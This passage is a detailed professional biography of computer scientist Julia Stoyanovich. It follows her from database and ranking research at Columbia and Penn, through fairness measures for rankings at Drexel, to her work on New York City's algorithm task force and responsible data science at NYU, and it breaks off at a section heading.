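# Julia Stoyanovich: a professional biography, from database research at Columbia to NYU's Center for Responsible AI

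## What did Julia Stoyanovich work on as a database researcher at Columbia and Penn?

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU). She directs its Center for Responsible AI, which promotes developing and using AI in ways that do good, limit harm and keep people accountable. Her university profile, NYU VIDA's *Julia Stoyanovich*, lists her as Institute Associate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering and Associate Professor of Data Science.

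She worked in industry before moving into database research, which led her to that work. In a *Drexel CCI Faculty Spotlight* interview for Drexel University, a later employer, she recalled attending a specialist mathematics high school in Belgrade, completing school in the United States and going on to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She could not decide between mathematics and computer science, so she majored in both. Computer science appealed to her more because it was young, with only fifty or sixty years of concepts to absorb, compared with "thousands of years' worth of concepts" in mathematics.

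Stoyanovich graduated in 1998 and spent about five years in New York as a software developer, data architect and database administrator. A talk notice from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics says she worked at "two start-ups and one real company". On her web page, she says those years led her to prefer working with real datasets and releasing results as open-source software or working prototypes. Her early papers reflect this preference, using data from a bookmarking site, a dating site and weather stations in the Russian Arctic.

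Stoyanovich earned a master's degree at Columbia University in 2004 and then a doctorate there under Kenneth Ross, a database researcher. She received the Michelman Award in 2008 for service to Columbia's computer science department, according to Benefunder's *Advancing data and knowledge management to promote equality and fairness*, a profile on a site that introduces researchers to donors. Benefunder dates the doctorate to 2009, while *Julia Stoyanovich*, an entry in Academic Tree's online family tree of researchers, gives 2010. The earlier year is more likely, since her postdoctoral fellowship began in 2009.

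Her dissertation was "Search and Ranking in Semantically Rich Applications". A database query returns the set of records that meet stated conditions, such as every two-bedroom flat in Brooklyn, without ranking them. That works for a payroll but is of little use when forty thousand records qualify. Ranking orders items or people by a score, as a search engine or a hiring tool does. A system that ranks can return the ten best records and, with a good method, stop looking once it has found them. "Semantically rich" applications have data that carry some information about meaning, such as the labels that users attach to a web page or the terms of a scientific vocabulary.

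At Columbia, Stoyanovich did some work on how fast databases can answer ordinary queries. A database can usually carry out the same query in several ways, called execution plans, and the fastest plan depends on how many records satisfy each condition. Choosing a new plan each time takes work, but reusing an old one can be slow when the values in the query change. *Automatically and adaptively determining execution plans for queries with parameter markers* (Fan, Lohman and colleagues, 2011), an IBM patent with Stoyanovich among its seven inventors, describes a way to learn which plan to use. A classifier, a program trained on examples to sort cases into categories, picks a plan based on the share of records that each condition will let through. When the mix of queries shifts, the system gathers new examples off-line and updates the classifier. IBM first filed the application in February 2007,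 and Stoyanovich, Ross and four of the other inventors wrote up related work as a Columbia technical report in 2008.

### Search that depends on who is searching

The ranking problem is harder when the right order differs from person to person. Stoyanovich, then at Columbia, studied such a case with Sihem Amer-Yahia of Yahoo Research, Michael Benedikt of Oxford and Laks Lakshmanan of the University of British Columbia in *Efficient Network-Aware Search in Collaborative Tagging Sites* (Amer-Yahia et al., 2008). Their data came from del.icio.us, where people saved web pages, labeled them with tags such as "software" or "music", and had ties to other users. The team wanted a search that counted only the tags from the searcher's own network.

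The definition is short. For a searcher *u*, a page *i* and a tag *t*, the score is the number of people in *u*'s network who gave page *i* the tag *t*:

score(*i*, *u*, *t*) = |Network(*u*) ∩ {*v* : *v* tagged *i* with *t*}|

For a query with several tags, the system adds up the scores for the single tags.

Suppose Pia, Quentin and Rosa have tagged page X "music", and Rosa and Sam have tagged page Y "music". Ana's network is Pia, Quentin and Rosa, and Ben's is Rosa and Sam.

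| Page | Who tagged it "music" | Score for Ana | Score for Ben | Highest score for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pia, Quentin, Rosa | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | Rosa, Sam | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ana should see X first and Ben should see Y first, although both typed the same word.

An ordinary search engine keeps, for every word, a list of pages already sorted by score. The obvious extension, keeping one such list for every pair of tag and searcher, gives fast answers but takes up a great deal of space. Using figures they considered modest, Amer-Yahia and colleagues estimated that the index would take up one terabyte for a site with 100,000 users and a million items, where each item has 20 tags and 5 percent of the users supply each tag.

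At the other extreme, the system keeps one list per tag for everybody, sorted by the last column of the table, which gives each page's highest score for any searcher. No searcher's true score for a page can exceed this upper bound, so the system can use it to decide when to stop. For Ben, it reads X first, with a bound of 3, but only one person in his network tagged X, so it has to go on. It then reads Y, which has a true score of 2. The bound at this point is also 2, so nothing further down the list can beat Y, and the search ends. With his own list, Ben would have had his answer after one step.

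The team measured the wasted steps on a month of del.icio.us activity, which after cleaning held 116,177 users and 2,322,458 acts of tagging. Separate lists for every searcher came to 62,973,876 entries and the shared lists to 74,181, about 850 times fewer. But searching the shared lists took many more steps. For the query "software programming", searchers with the busiest networks needed 1,674 reads on average from the shared lists, against 52 from lists of their own. Searchers with the quietest networks needed 18,036 reads from the shared lists and 61 from their own. The shared lists slowed searches most for people with the least tagging activity around them, because the bounds in a shared list come from whoever has the highest score.

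The team then tried clustering as a compromise. If searchers with overlapping networks share a list, its bounds are closer to each member's true scores. The team proved that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, even for two groups, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. So they used existing clustering software, which finds decent groups but doesn't guarantee the best ones. With 200 groups and the better of two clustering methods, the index had 4,448,717 entries, about a fourteenth of the full version. Under one of the team's two search algorithms, the number of reads and look-ups fell by 72 to 83 percent on average compared with the shared lists.

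Grouping the taggers took far less space still and worked even better for some searchers. Between 46 and 68 percent of searchers had networks that fell into at most three groups of taggers per tag, and for them the number of reads fell by 94 to 97 percent. The method did much worse for others. One searcher's 323 taggers were scattered over 80 groups, and the number of reads rose 26-fold. The team therefore recommended the method only for searchers the system could identify in advance as likely to benefit.

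These results measure efficiency on a fairly small test, with six queries built from four popular tags and thirty searchers for each query. To address whether people prefer results from their own network, the team relied on an earlier study that Stoyanovich had written with Amer-Yahia and others. The scoring is also crude because it counts everyone in the network equally. *Network-aware Search in Social Tagging Applications*, a later paper on the same problem, describes earlier work as either making strong simplifying assumptions or failing to scale even to applications of moderate size. It derives the weight of each person's tags from the social ties.

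A network can be inferred when users have not declared one. In the 2008 experiments, two people had a tie if they had given at least two of the same pages the same tag. A Yahoo patent by Amer-Yahia, Stoyanovich and three others, *Social behavior analysis and inferring social networks for a recommendation system* (Google Patents), extended this idea. The system infers networks for each topic from what people tag, uses them to recommend pages or people, and explains its recommendations. If it has learned that "baking" and "grilling" belong under "cooking", it can recommend a cookbook site to someone who grills and explain that other people interested in cooking liked it. The patent office granted the patent in December 2011.

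### When the top of the list is all alike

In 2009, Stoyanovich and Amer-Yahia published a method called rank-aware clustering, for cases where a correct ranking still makes data hard to explore because the top results are too alike. The Max Planck talk notice gives an example from online dating. A user asks for partners between 20 and 40 and sorts them by income. The first screens fill up with people in their late thirties who have an MBA and work in finance, and everyone else comes much further down. Rank-aware clustering finds groups of results that share a combination of attributes connected with the ranking, and shows the groups so that the user can explore beyond the first of them. Stoyanovich and Amer-Yahia tested it on data from Yahoo's dating site and ran a large user study. The aim was to show more variety to the person searching, and Stoyanovich took up fairness to the people in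 the list only later.

With Ross, she turned to ranking search results in scientific literature. PubMed, the main index of articles in the life sciences, often returns hundreds or thousands of results for a search. Specialists at the US National Library of Medicine label its articles with terms from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of medical subjects arranged from broad to narrow. In *Semantic Ranking and Result Visualization for Life Sciences Publications*, Stoyanovich, Mee and Ross (2010) used those labels and the structure of the vocabulary to score how well an article's subjects match the query. This ranks articles by meaning in a limited sense, since it relies on human indexers to understand them.

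A year later, Stoyanovich, Lodha and colleagues (2011) presented a working version, *SkylineSearch*, which plots articles by relevance and publication date. In database research, a "skyline" is the set of items that no other item beats on every count, so an older article stays in view if it is more relevant than anything newer. Scientists could use *SkylineSearch* on a Columbia server, in keeping with Stoyanovich's wish to put prototypes in front of their intended users.

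### Tracing results back to their sources at Penn

By then Stoyanovich had moved to the University of Pennsylvania as a postdoctoral researcher with Susan Davidson. From 2009 to 2011 she held a Computing Innovations Fellowship for a project titled "Data exploration in biological repositories". The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of her research, funded the fellowship through the Computing Research Association. She also began to study preference data, such as ballots or ratings, which records how people order a set of options. In the Max Planck talk, she argued that merging everyone's ratings into one list can produce an order that suits nobody, and proposed first looking for groups of raters who broadly agree.

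Davidson studied provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and which steps produced it. Stoyanovich co-wrote *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) with Davidson and Val Tannen at Penn, Tova Milo and Yael Amsterdamer in Tel Aviv, and Daniel Deutch at Ben Gurion University. The title plays on Pig Latin, a programming language for analyzing very large datasets, and Lipstick, the team's system for recording provenance in programs written in that language.

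Their running example is a workflow, a chain of processing steps, for buying a car. A buyer names a model. Four dealers each compute a bid after checking their stock and recent sales of it and whether this buyer has asked before. The next step picks the lowest bid, and the buyer accepts or declines. A buyer who declines and comes back gets the same bid or a lower one, so the outcome can depend on earlier runs as well as the current request.

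Provenance systems for workflows usually treated each step as a black box and assumed that its output depended on all of its input. A user can learn from such a record which dealer bid what, but not which cars on the lot affected the winning bid or whether a dealer would still have made the sale without a particular Prius. Database researchers already had a finer method for single queries, and Amsterdamer and colleagues extended it to whole workflows.

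The method labels every record and combines the labels as the program runs. If a result needs both record *a* and record *b*, its provenance is *a* · *b*. If either would have been enough, its provenance is *a* + *b*. To see what would have happened without *a*, the user deletes *a*. A result with provenance *a* · *b* then disappears, while one with *a* + *b* remains because *b* is enough to produce it. Lipstick stores these combinations as a graph, so results with a common history can share parts of the graph.

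In the paper's example, a dealer has one Accord and two Civics and bids $20,000 on a request for a Civic. Deleting one Civic from the graph reduces the dealer's count from two to one, but a bid still exists. Deleting the buyer's request removes nearly everything except the cars in stock and the records that each step had run. Because a full graph soon becomes too large to read, users can also "zoom out" of a step to hide its inner workings and zoom back in later.

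In a test with 20,000 cars, each sale depended on an average of 415 cars, about 2 percent of the total, and on two of the inputs from buyers. The black-box assumption would have tied each sale to all 20,000 cars and all 10,000 inputs. Keeping the finer record slowed the workflow. The average run went from 2.7 seconds to 7 with ten past bids per dealer, and from 3.8 to 11.9 with a hundred. In a second test, with real observations from Arctic weather stations, the extra time was between 16.5 and 35 percent. Amsterdamer and colleagues called the overhead manageable, which is fair for the weather test but somewhat understates the slowdown in the car test, where runs with a hundred past bids took about three times as long. Once the graph was in memory, most deletion queries took less than a thousandth of a second.

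The fine detail also stops wherever a step calls outside code. For example, a user could see that the dealer's pricing formula had received a count of two Civics, but not how that count affected the price.

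## How did her research at Drexel come to include fairness and data ethics?

Stoyanovich joined Drexel University in Philadelphia in 2012 as an assistant professor in its College of Information Science and Technology. That year she also had a part-time post at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow. In 2013 she moved to Drexel's computer science department and stayed there until leaving for NYU in 2018. Throughout these years she worked on preference data and on graphs that change over time, and she still listed both on her web page in 2021, alongside data ethics. She began her work on ethics with the same co-authors, and the same grants probably funded it at first.

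### Uncertain preferences and changing graphs

Her research on preference data continued her work at Penn on raters who disagree. She collaborated mainly with Benny Kimelfeld, a database researcher at the Technion in Israel. The computer science bibliography dblp lists six papers on the subject that the two wrote with others between 2014 and 2018. According to Benefunder, such research can be used in elections, product recommendations and the analysis of genomic data.

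If every voter has ranked every candidate, an ordinary database can count how many put Cy above Ada. But voters often rank only a few candidates, so the database has to assign probabilities to the possible ways of completing each voter's ranking. One way to do this is with the Mallows model, which Stoyanovich and her co-authors used. It starts with one central order and multiplies the weight of any other order by a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each pair of candidates that order reverses, so orders with more reversals are less likely.

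Suppose a group of voters centers on the order Ada, Bo, Cy, the fixed number is 0.5, and the query is how likely a voter in this group is to prefer Cy to Ada. The central order has a weight of 1. Two orders reverse one pair and weigh 0.5 each, two reverse two pairs and weigh 0.25 each, and the complete reversal weighs 0.125, for a total of 2.625. Cy comes before Ada in the last three orders, which together weigh 0.625, so the answer is 0.625 / 2.625, or about 24 percent. Three candidates have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so much of the research with Kimelfeld dealt with ways to compute such answers without going through every order.

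Stoyanovich studied changing graphs mostly with Vera Zaychik Moffitt, also at Drexel. A graph here is a set of people or things with links between them, such as researchers linked by the papers they wrote together. Their query language, Portal, works on graphs that record when each link existed and when each fact about a person was true.

In *Querying Billion-Edge Evolving Property Graphs with Portal*, Stoyanovich (2020) illustrated the difficulty with the query "Is there a path from Ann to Cat?" Ann has a link to Bob at times 2 and 3, and Bob has a link to Cat at time 4. No path connects Ann to Cat at any single moment, but there is one over time, because a message could go from Ann to Bob at time 3 and on to Cat at time 4. Each answer is correct for some purpose, so the language has to let users specify which kind of path they mean.

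### "Data, Responsibly"

Stoyanovich came to data ethics partly through a project on controlling access to shared data. From 2012 she worked with Serge Abiteboul, of the French research institute Inria, on Webdamlog, a rule-based language for people who keep data on separate machines and want to share some of it. Gerome Miklau of the University of Massachusetts Amherst joined in 2013. A Webdamlog rule might, for example, collect every photo that a person's friends took at a party into one album. The album would then contain photos from several owners, who may have given different people permission to see them. With Zaychik Moffitt, the three designed access control for the language. It used provenance, her subject at Penn, to identify the data behind a result and used the permissions on that data to determine who could read the result.

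She had probably begun to write about fairness by then. Her undated profile on Benefunder lists no award after 2012, so it most likely predates the grants she received in 2015. One of the two projects in it, "Making Data Fair", is based on the argument that results are not objective just because a computer produced them, since both the collection and the analysis of data may reflect the biases of the people who designed them. The project's technical part covered how to judge whether a dataset or a method is fair. It also covered what citizens need to know to judge claims based on data, and what governments should make companies disclose about their methods.

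In 2016 Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau gave a tutorial called "Data Responsibly" at EDBT, a European database conference. In it they urged database researchers to treat fairness, neutrality and transparency as problems for their own field. Until then, most of the technical work on these problems had come from researchers in data mining and algorithms. That July the three ran a seminar of the same name at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, with Gerhard Weikum of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Stoyanovich's co-author on a 2007 paper. They intended the seminar to produce an agenda for research and teaching.

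Database theorists were also becoming more interested in the subject. Abiteboul, Kimelfeld and Stoyanovich were among 21 authors who set out the field's priorities after another Dagstuhl meeting, in April 2016. Their report, *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* (Abiteboul, Arenas et al., 2017), made ethics one of seven themes, though they described principles for ethical data management as "just beginning to emerge". They thought mathematical methods could help protect privacy, check that companies comply with regulations, and ensure that an analysis represents the underlying data fairly.

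### A fairness measure for rankings

Stoyanovich's first technical paper on fairness was about ranking, which had also been the subject of her dissertation. In October 2016, she and Ke Yang, who was also at Drexel, proposed ways to measure how a ranking treats a protected group in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016). Members of a protected group share a trait, such as sex or race, and discrimination based on that trait is unlawful or a concern.

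Most earlier measures of discrimination applied to yes-or-no decisions, such as who gets a loan. Under a common test, statistical parity, the protected group's share of good outcomes should match its share of the population. A ranking has no single good outcome, since tenth place is better than twentieth but worse than fifth. So Yang and Stoyanovich tested for parity at a series of cut-offs, such as the top 10 and the top 20, and gave more weight to those nearer the top of the ranking. They took the weighting from a standard measure of search quality, which gives less weight to results further down the page.

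Their main measure is the normalized discounted difference, or rND. For *N* candidates it is

rND = (1/*Z*) × Σ (1/log₂ *i*) × | (protected in top *i*)/*i* − (protected overall)/*N* |, for *i* = 10, 20, …, *N*

At each cut-off, the formula takes the absolute difference between the protected group's share of the top *i* and its share of the whole list, and multiplies it by 1/log₂ *i*. It then adds the results and divides the sum by *Z*, the largest total possible for a list of that length with a protected group of that size. The score runs from 0 for parity at every cut-off to 1 for the most unequal ranking possible.

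For example, a ranking might have 20 candidates, 10 of them from the protected group, with 2 of those 10 in the top ten. At the first cut-off, the top ten, the group's share is 0.2, compared with 0.5 overall, so the gap is 0.3. Multiplying that gap by the weight, 1/log₂ 10 or about 0.301, gives 0.090. The second cut-off covers the whole list, so its gap is zero and the total stays at 0.090. The worst possible ranking has nobody from the group in the top ten, so its gap there is 0.5 and its total is 0.151. Dividing 0.090 by 0.151 gives 0.6.

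The weight cancels out when only one cut-off matters, but it affects the score in longer lists. Suppose there are 40 candidates, half of them from the protected group. One ranking gives the group 3 of the first 10 places, 10 of the first 20 and 15 of the first 30, and its rND is 0.20. Another gives the group 5 of the first 10 places, 6 of the first 20 and 15 of the first 30. Each ranking has a single gap of 0.2, but the second ranking's gap is lower down the list, so its rND is only 0.15.

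To check how rND behaves, Yang and Stoyanovich wrote a program that produces rankings with a chosen degree of bias. It keeps the protected group and everyone else in two queues, each in its original order, and fills the list by repeatedly taking the next person from one of them. A setting *f* is the probability of choosing the protected queue. At *f* = 0 the protected group comes last, and at *f* = 0.5 the two groups mix evenly until one queue runs out. In lists of 1,000 people with 200, 500 or 800 protected members, rND was lowest when *f* matched the protected group's share of the list.

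They also applied the measure to records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica had collected for an investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. With Black defendants as the protected group, ranking by predicted risk of reoffending gave an rND of 0.44, and ranking by number of prior arrests gave 0.23. With women as the protected group, the figures were 0.15 and 0.11.

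These scores are hard to interpret on their own. The measure treats both groups alike, so in the example with 20 candidates, 8 protected candidates in the top ten would also have given 0.6. For COMPAS, where a high place means a high predicted risk, the 0.44 does not show which group was nearer the top. A second measure in the paper, rKL, compares the whole mix of groups at each cut-off and works with more than two groups. It gave only 0.17 for the predicted risk and 0.04 for prior arrests. Yang and Stoyanovich did not set a level at which a ranking becomes unfair under either measure.

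The measure also does not account for errors in the scores behind the ranking. If an employer ranks applicants by a test that underrates women, rND can show that few women reach the top, but the result would be the same if the test were accurate and the women who applied had less of the relevant experience. If the women who applied were much stronger than the men, a ranking with the same share of women in every block of ten would get a perfect score even though the test had held the women back. The measure also cannot detect that some people never got onto the list. The order within each block of ten does not affect the score, so two protected candidates in first and second place give the same score as two in ninth and tenth.

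Chance also affects the score, especially in short lists. A random shuffle of the 20 candidates puts exactly five from each group in the top ten only about a third of the time, and every other result scores above zero. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017) used a statistical test to decide whether a group's shortfall is too large, and built rankings that pass the test. They reused Yang and Stoyanovich's program to calibrate their method. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) compared fairness measures for rankings, examined how sensitive the measures are to design choices and settings, and concluded that the measures still needed work.

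Yang and Stoyanovich also adapted an existing machine learning method to try to produce fairer rankings. They tested it on 1,000 loan applicants, with people under 25 as the protected group. Unfairness fell to a low level in both tests, but the new scores were considerably further from the originals in the test that ranked applicants by loan size. They called these results preliminary.

*Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler approach that leaves the data unchanged. Many rankings combine several attributes using weights that somebody has chosen, and a university that weights grades and test scores equally might be just as happy with a split of 55 to 45. The system checks whether the proposed weights meet the user's fairness criteria and, if they do not, suggests the smallest change to the weights that would meet them.

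### The grants

| Years | Funder | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google Research Award | Identifying ranked agreement among raters |
| 2015–2017 | NSF, CRII program for new researchers | Managing preference data |
| 2015–2017 | US-Israel Binational Science Foundation | Aggregation methods for partial preferences |
| 2015–2017 | NSF, supplement to the Binational grant | Aggregation methods for partial preferences |
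| 2017–2021 | NSF, BIGDATA program | Foundations of responsible data management |
| 2018–2023 | NSF, CAREER program for early-career faculty | Querying evolving graphs |

Grants for research on preferences very probably funded her first fairness paper. Yang and Stoyanovich credited two NSF grants and one from the Binational Science Foundation, which matches the three grants Stoyanovich had in 2016, all for preference research.

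The BIGDATA award was her first large grant for fairness itself. Drexel was the lead university and Stoyanovich was the principal investigator. According to the University of Washington's project page, *Responsible Data Science*, the grant was worth $1.6 million and ran from September 2017 to August 2021. Her co-investigators were Miklau, Bill Howe of the University of Washington and H. V. Jagadish of the University of Michigan, and each university had its own NSF grant number. The University of Massachusetts's share was $365,000, according to its NSF record as reproduced by Grantome, a database of research grants.

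NSF makes CAREER awards on applications submitted the previous summer, so Stoyanovich would have applied for hers from Drexel. Most of the award's five years came after she moved to NYU.

The BIGDATA project was about responsible data management, which means building fairness, transparency and data protection into every stage of collecting, preparing and using data. One of its three aims was to find and combine datasets responsibly. Another was to develop a general way for users to state fairness and diversity requirements in a query and have the system enforce them. The third concerned sharing sensitive data and the conflict between privacy and transparency. In 2017, Haoyue Ping, Stoyanovich and Howe had already published *DataSynthesizer*, a tool for sharing such data that generates artificial records to stand in for real ones.

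The argument for starting so early is that a model can fit its data and still misrepresent the world. "The history of our society is embedded in the data," Stoyanovich told Drexel University in late 2017. In EXEL Magazine, a Drexel publication, she gave the example of software that decides where to send police cars. She pointed out that the historical data behind such decisions reflects where the police used to patrol heavily, which is not necessarily where most crime takes place.

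Her talks on the project also explained what to do about such problems. Suppose a city uses past records to recommend services to homeless people, and the recommendations work less well for the young. If the records lack mental health information for young people, finding another dataset may help more than fixing the model. If the records include too few minors because agencies did not share their data, changing the model is unlikely to help, and the city should help the agencies share the data lawfully.

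By then she was also helping to write codes of ethics. She served on the task force for the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computer science, and on another task force, backed by Bloomberg and two data organizations, that was drafting a code for data scientists. She was on the steering committee of FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and was planning a course on responsible data analysis. Her slides *Towards responsible data science* (Stoyanovich, 2018) listed a second affiliation, with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

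### A nutritional label

A fairness score is of little use to people who see only the finished ranking. In August 2016, Stoyanovich and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, published "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers", an essay on making rankings more transparent. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, including Howe, Jagadish and Miklau, turned the idea into software in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018). A nutritional label here is a short, standard summary of what went into a dataset, ranking or automated decision. The team argued that people who use a ranking should not have to investigate it themselves, just as shoppers don't have to test their food to learn what is in it. They wanted the vendor, who knows how the ranking works, to explain it.

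Their tool, Ranking Facts, takes a table of data and a scoring formula and produces the label. The team's main example is a ranking of computer science departments whose formula includes average scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The paper describes five parts of the label, though it gives the total as six.

| Part | What it displays | In the departments example |
|---|---|---|
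| Recipe | The attributes in the scoring formula and their weights | GRE scores are in the formula |
| Ingredients | The attributes most strongly associated with a high place, whether or not they are in the formula | GRE scores have little to do with the result |
| Stability | How easily a small change in the data or weights would change the order | A detailed view plots the scores for the top ten and the whole list |
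| Fairness | The results of three statistical tests for a chosen attribute | The tests compare large and small departments |
| Diversity | Each category's share of the top ten and of the whole list | Every department in the top ten is large |

The label is most informative where the recipe and the ingredients differ. GRE scores are in the formula, but they hardly separate the top ten departments from the rest, because both groups have much the same range of scores and nearly the same median. Someone who read only the formula would conclude that the scores help to decide a department's place. To find the attributes that matter, the team suggested linear models or a method from Stoyanovich's earlier work on clustering ranked results.

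The stability part fits a straight line to the scores in order of rank. A nearly flat line means that adjacent items have almost the same score and could easily change places. In the example, the label marks a ranking as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or less. But multiplying every weight by ten makes the line ten times as steep without changing the order, so this threshold means little unless the scores are on a standard scale.

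The fairness part could handle only attributes with two values, so it could compare men with women but not several ethnic groups. Its tests all measured statistical parity, and as with rND, a "fair" result does not rule out bias in the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues planned to add measures for more than two groups and to suggest better formulas. They demonstrated the tool on the departments, the COMPAS data and loan applicants, but did not report testing whether readers understood the label or made better decisions with it.

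## How did she come to found the Center for Responsible AI at NYU?

In May 2018 New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed Stoyanovich, then at Drexel, to a task force on the city government's use of algorithms. Later that year she moved to NYU, where she took two assistant professorships, one in computer science and engineering at the Tandon School of Engineering and one at the Center for Data Science. She became an associate professor in 2021, and her Center for Data Science profile dates the Tandon title from that September.

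By then she was also directing a new research center. One of its first programs taught the public about algorithms. The task force had asked the city to do this, and in her view the city had neglected it.

### The city task force

The task force studied automated decision systems, software that processes data about people and makes or helps make decisions that affect their lives. New York used algorithms to place children in public schools, distribute police officers and detect Medicaid fraud, according to Drexel University's *N.Y. Mayor Taps Drexel Professor For First Algorithm Quality-Control Task Force*. The City Council's Local Law 49 of 2018, the first law of its kind in the United States, had required the mayor to set up the task force. Its 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers, came from city agencies, universities, companies and civil rights groups. Stoyanovich told Technical.ly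 that only a handful had technical expertise in computer science.

The law asked for recommendations on six matters, which the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) listed in its final report:

- which systems should come under the new procedures
- how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how the city could check whether a system falls more heavily on people of a particular race, age, disability or other trait
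- what the city should do for people whom such a system harms
- what the public should be able to learn about each system
- whether the city could archive old systems and their data

The members could only advise. The law gave them no power to demand information and let the city withhold anything that was proprietary or might interfere with policing or public safety.

Nearly a year later, in April 2019, Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, a fellow member from Cornell University and Microsoft Research, testified to the City Council that the city had not identified "even a single system" for the task force to examine, despite numerous requests (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019). The day before the hearing, officials had suggested for the first time that two examples might follow, but gave no date. The task force had also designed "ADS Cards", forms that asked the people who build and run a system for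 specific details about it. The cards drew on research that included Stoyanovich's nutritional label for rankings. The city had the group abandon them at the start of 2019, for reasons the two said remained unclear.

They asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give members the legal authority to request them. They also wanted more time if needed and closer Council oversight.

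City officials attributed the delay mainly to privacy and security concerns and to the law's definition of an automated decision system, which they said was so broad that it could cover a calculator. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and head of the Mayor's Office of Operations, said that examples from the transportation and education departments were on the way and that some dissent was natural. Stoyanovich called the privacy concerns an "excuse" in The Verge's *New York City's algorithm task force is fracturing*. She said "there was really no point in forming the task force at all" if no examples came.

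The definition was a problem because it covered any computerized algorithm that helps someone make a decision, which might include a spreadsheet used to add up a column. That breadth helps explain why there was no complete list, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of a single example, since a system that assigns children to schools plainly qualified. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that the city might have valid privacy concerns, but objected that nobody could weigh them without basic details of an actual system.

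The members eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Their report, published in November 2019, names the departments but does not describe the systems or what the members learned from them. The main one of its 27 recommendations was to create a central office to guide agencies and help them decide which systems needed the most attention. Agencies would report on those systems and publish what the law allowed, and the city would develop a way to check them for disproportionate effects. The members disagreed over whether the office should have enforcement powers and how detailed the recommendations should be. They sometimes reached consensus by settling for more general wording.

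De Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on November 19, 2019. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of NYU's AI Now Institute, said that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information and that someone could have written the report without convening a task force. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate who had attended some meetings, described delays that ended in "outright denials". A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended three of several dozen meetings and events and had misrepresented the process, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019).

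The mayor's office said 19 of the 20 members and chairs had agreed on the recommendations. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a city spokesperson cited the four examples as evidence that members had seen real systems. Both accounts can be true, since members got some access late in the process and the recommendations they agreed on were mostly general.

Stoyanovich was milder by the end than she had been in April. She said in PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) that the city could have done more from the beginning to give members access, but that the report was "significant progress" and that the group's job had been to advise. She cared most about public education. In a statement for the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019), she called the new post a necessary step and said she looked forward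 to evidence that the city was committed to a broad education effort. She argued that people needed to understand these systems to get past both "techno-optimism and techno-bashing". She made the same case for a middle ground at the launch of an NYU alliance for public interest technology.

The new post lasted a little over two years. Eric Adams had welcomed the task force in 2018 as Brooklyn borough president, but as mayor he discontinued the officer's position in the City of New York's *Executive Order 3* (2022), which brought the city's technology offices together. Information was still lacking after the task force ended. "We don't actually know where government entities or businesses use these systems," Stoyanovich said in NYU Tandon's *Why it's so hard to regulate algorithms*, giving this as one reason concrete rules are hard to write.

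### Harm before the model

While she served on the task force, Stoyanovich started a course called Responsible Data Science. She taught it at the Center for Data Science in spring 2019 and put all the materials online. By late 2020 she was teaching the subject to undergraduates as well as graduate students. She and Armanda Lewis, an NYU colleague, wrote a paper about the course, "Teaching Responsible Data Science". They argued that technical students tend to treat an ethics course with only readings as a distraction from their real work, so a good course has to combine readings with coding and data analysis.

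She made the research case in "Responsible Data Management", a 2020 paper with Bill Howe and H. V. Jagadish, her partners on the BIGDATA grant. A revised version in 2022 added Serge Abiteboul and Sebastian Schelter, a data management researcher, as co-authors. Its central argument, which was also behind the grant, is that harm can enter a system before anyone trains a model. Someone has to choose, combine and filter the data and decide how to handle gaps, and each choice can change whom the data represents.

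Stoyanovich used coronavirus testing as an example in *Is AI Effective If It Isn't Equitable and Responsible?*, a sponsored article in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Early in the pandemic, officials in many states chose testing sites based on who the first patients were. Those patients came largely from affluent, white communities, so the tests went there while the virus spread through poorer neighborhoods.

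Routine data cleaning can do similar damage. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 400 of them from group A. The application form asks for a test score that many people in group A lack because their schools never offered the test. An analyst deletes every incomplete record, which removes 200 people from group A and 50 others. The employer's software then shortlists a tenth of the remaining applicants in each group.

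| Stage | Group A | Everyone else | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Deleted as incomplete | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Left in the data | 200 | 550 | 26.7% |
| Shortlisted | 20 | 55 | 26.7% |

The software picked 10 percent of each group in the cleaned data, so anyone who checks it against that data will find nothing wrong. Of everyone who applied, it picked 5 percent of group A and about 9 percent of the others. The analyst caused that gap by removing 200 people while cleaning the data, without looking at anyone's group. Changing the model can't bring them back, because their records never reached it.

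Deleting records does not always have this effect. If the same fraction of each group had incomplete forms, group A's share would have stayed at 40 percent. Filling in the blanks would keep everyone in the pool, but an average taken mostly from other applicants may be a poor guess for someone in group A. A sensible precaution is to compare each group's share before and after every step. Stoyanovich worked with Schelter and others on mlinspect, software that makes such comparisons as a program prepares its data.

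### Two founders or one

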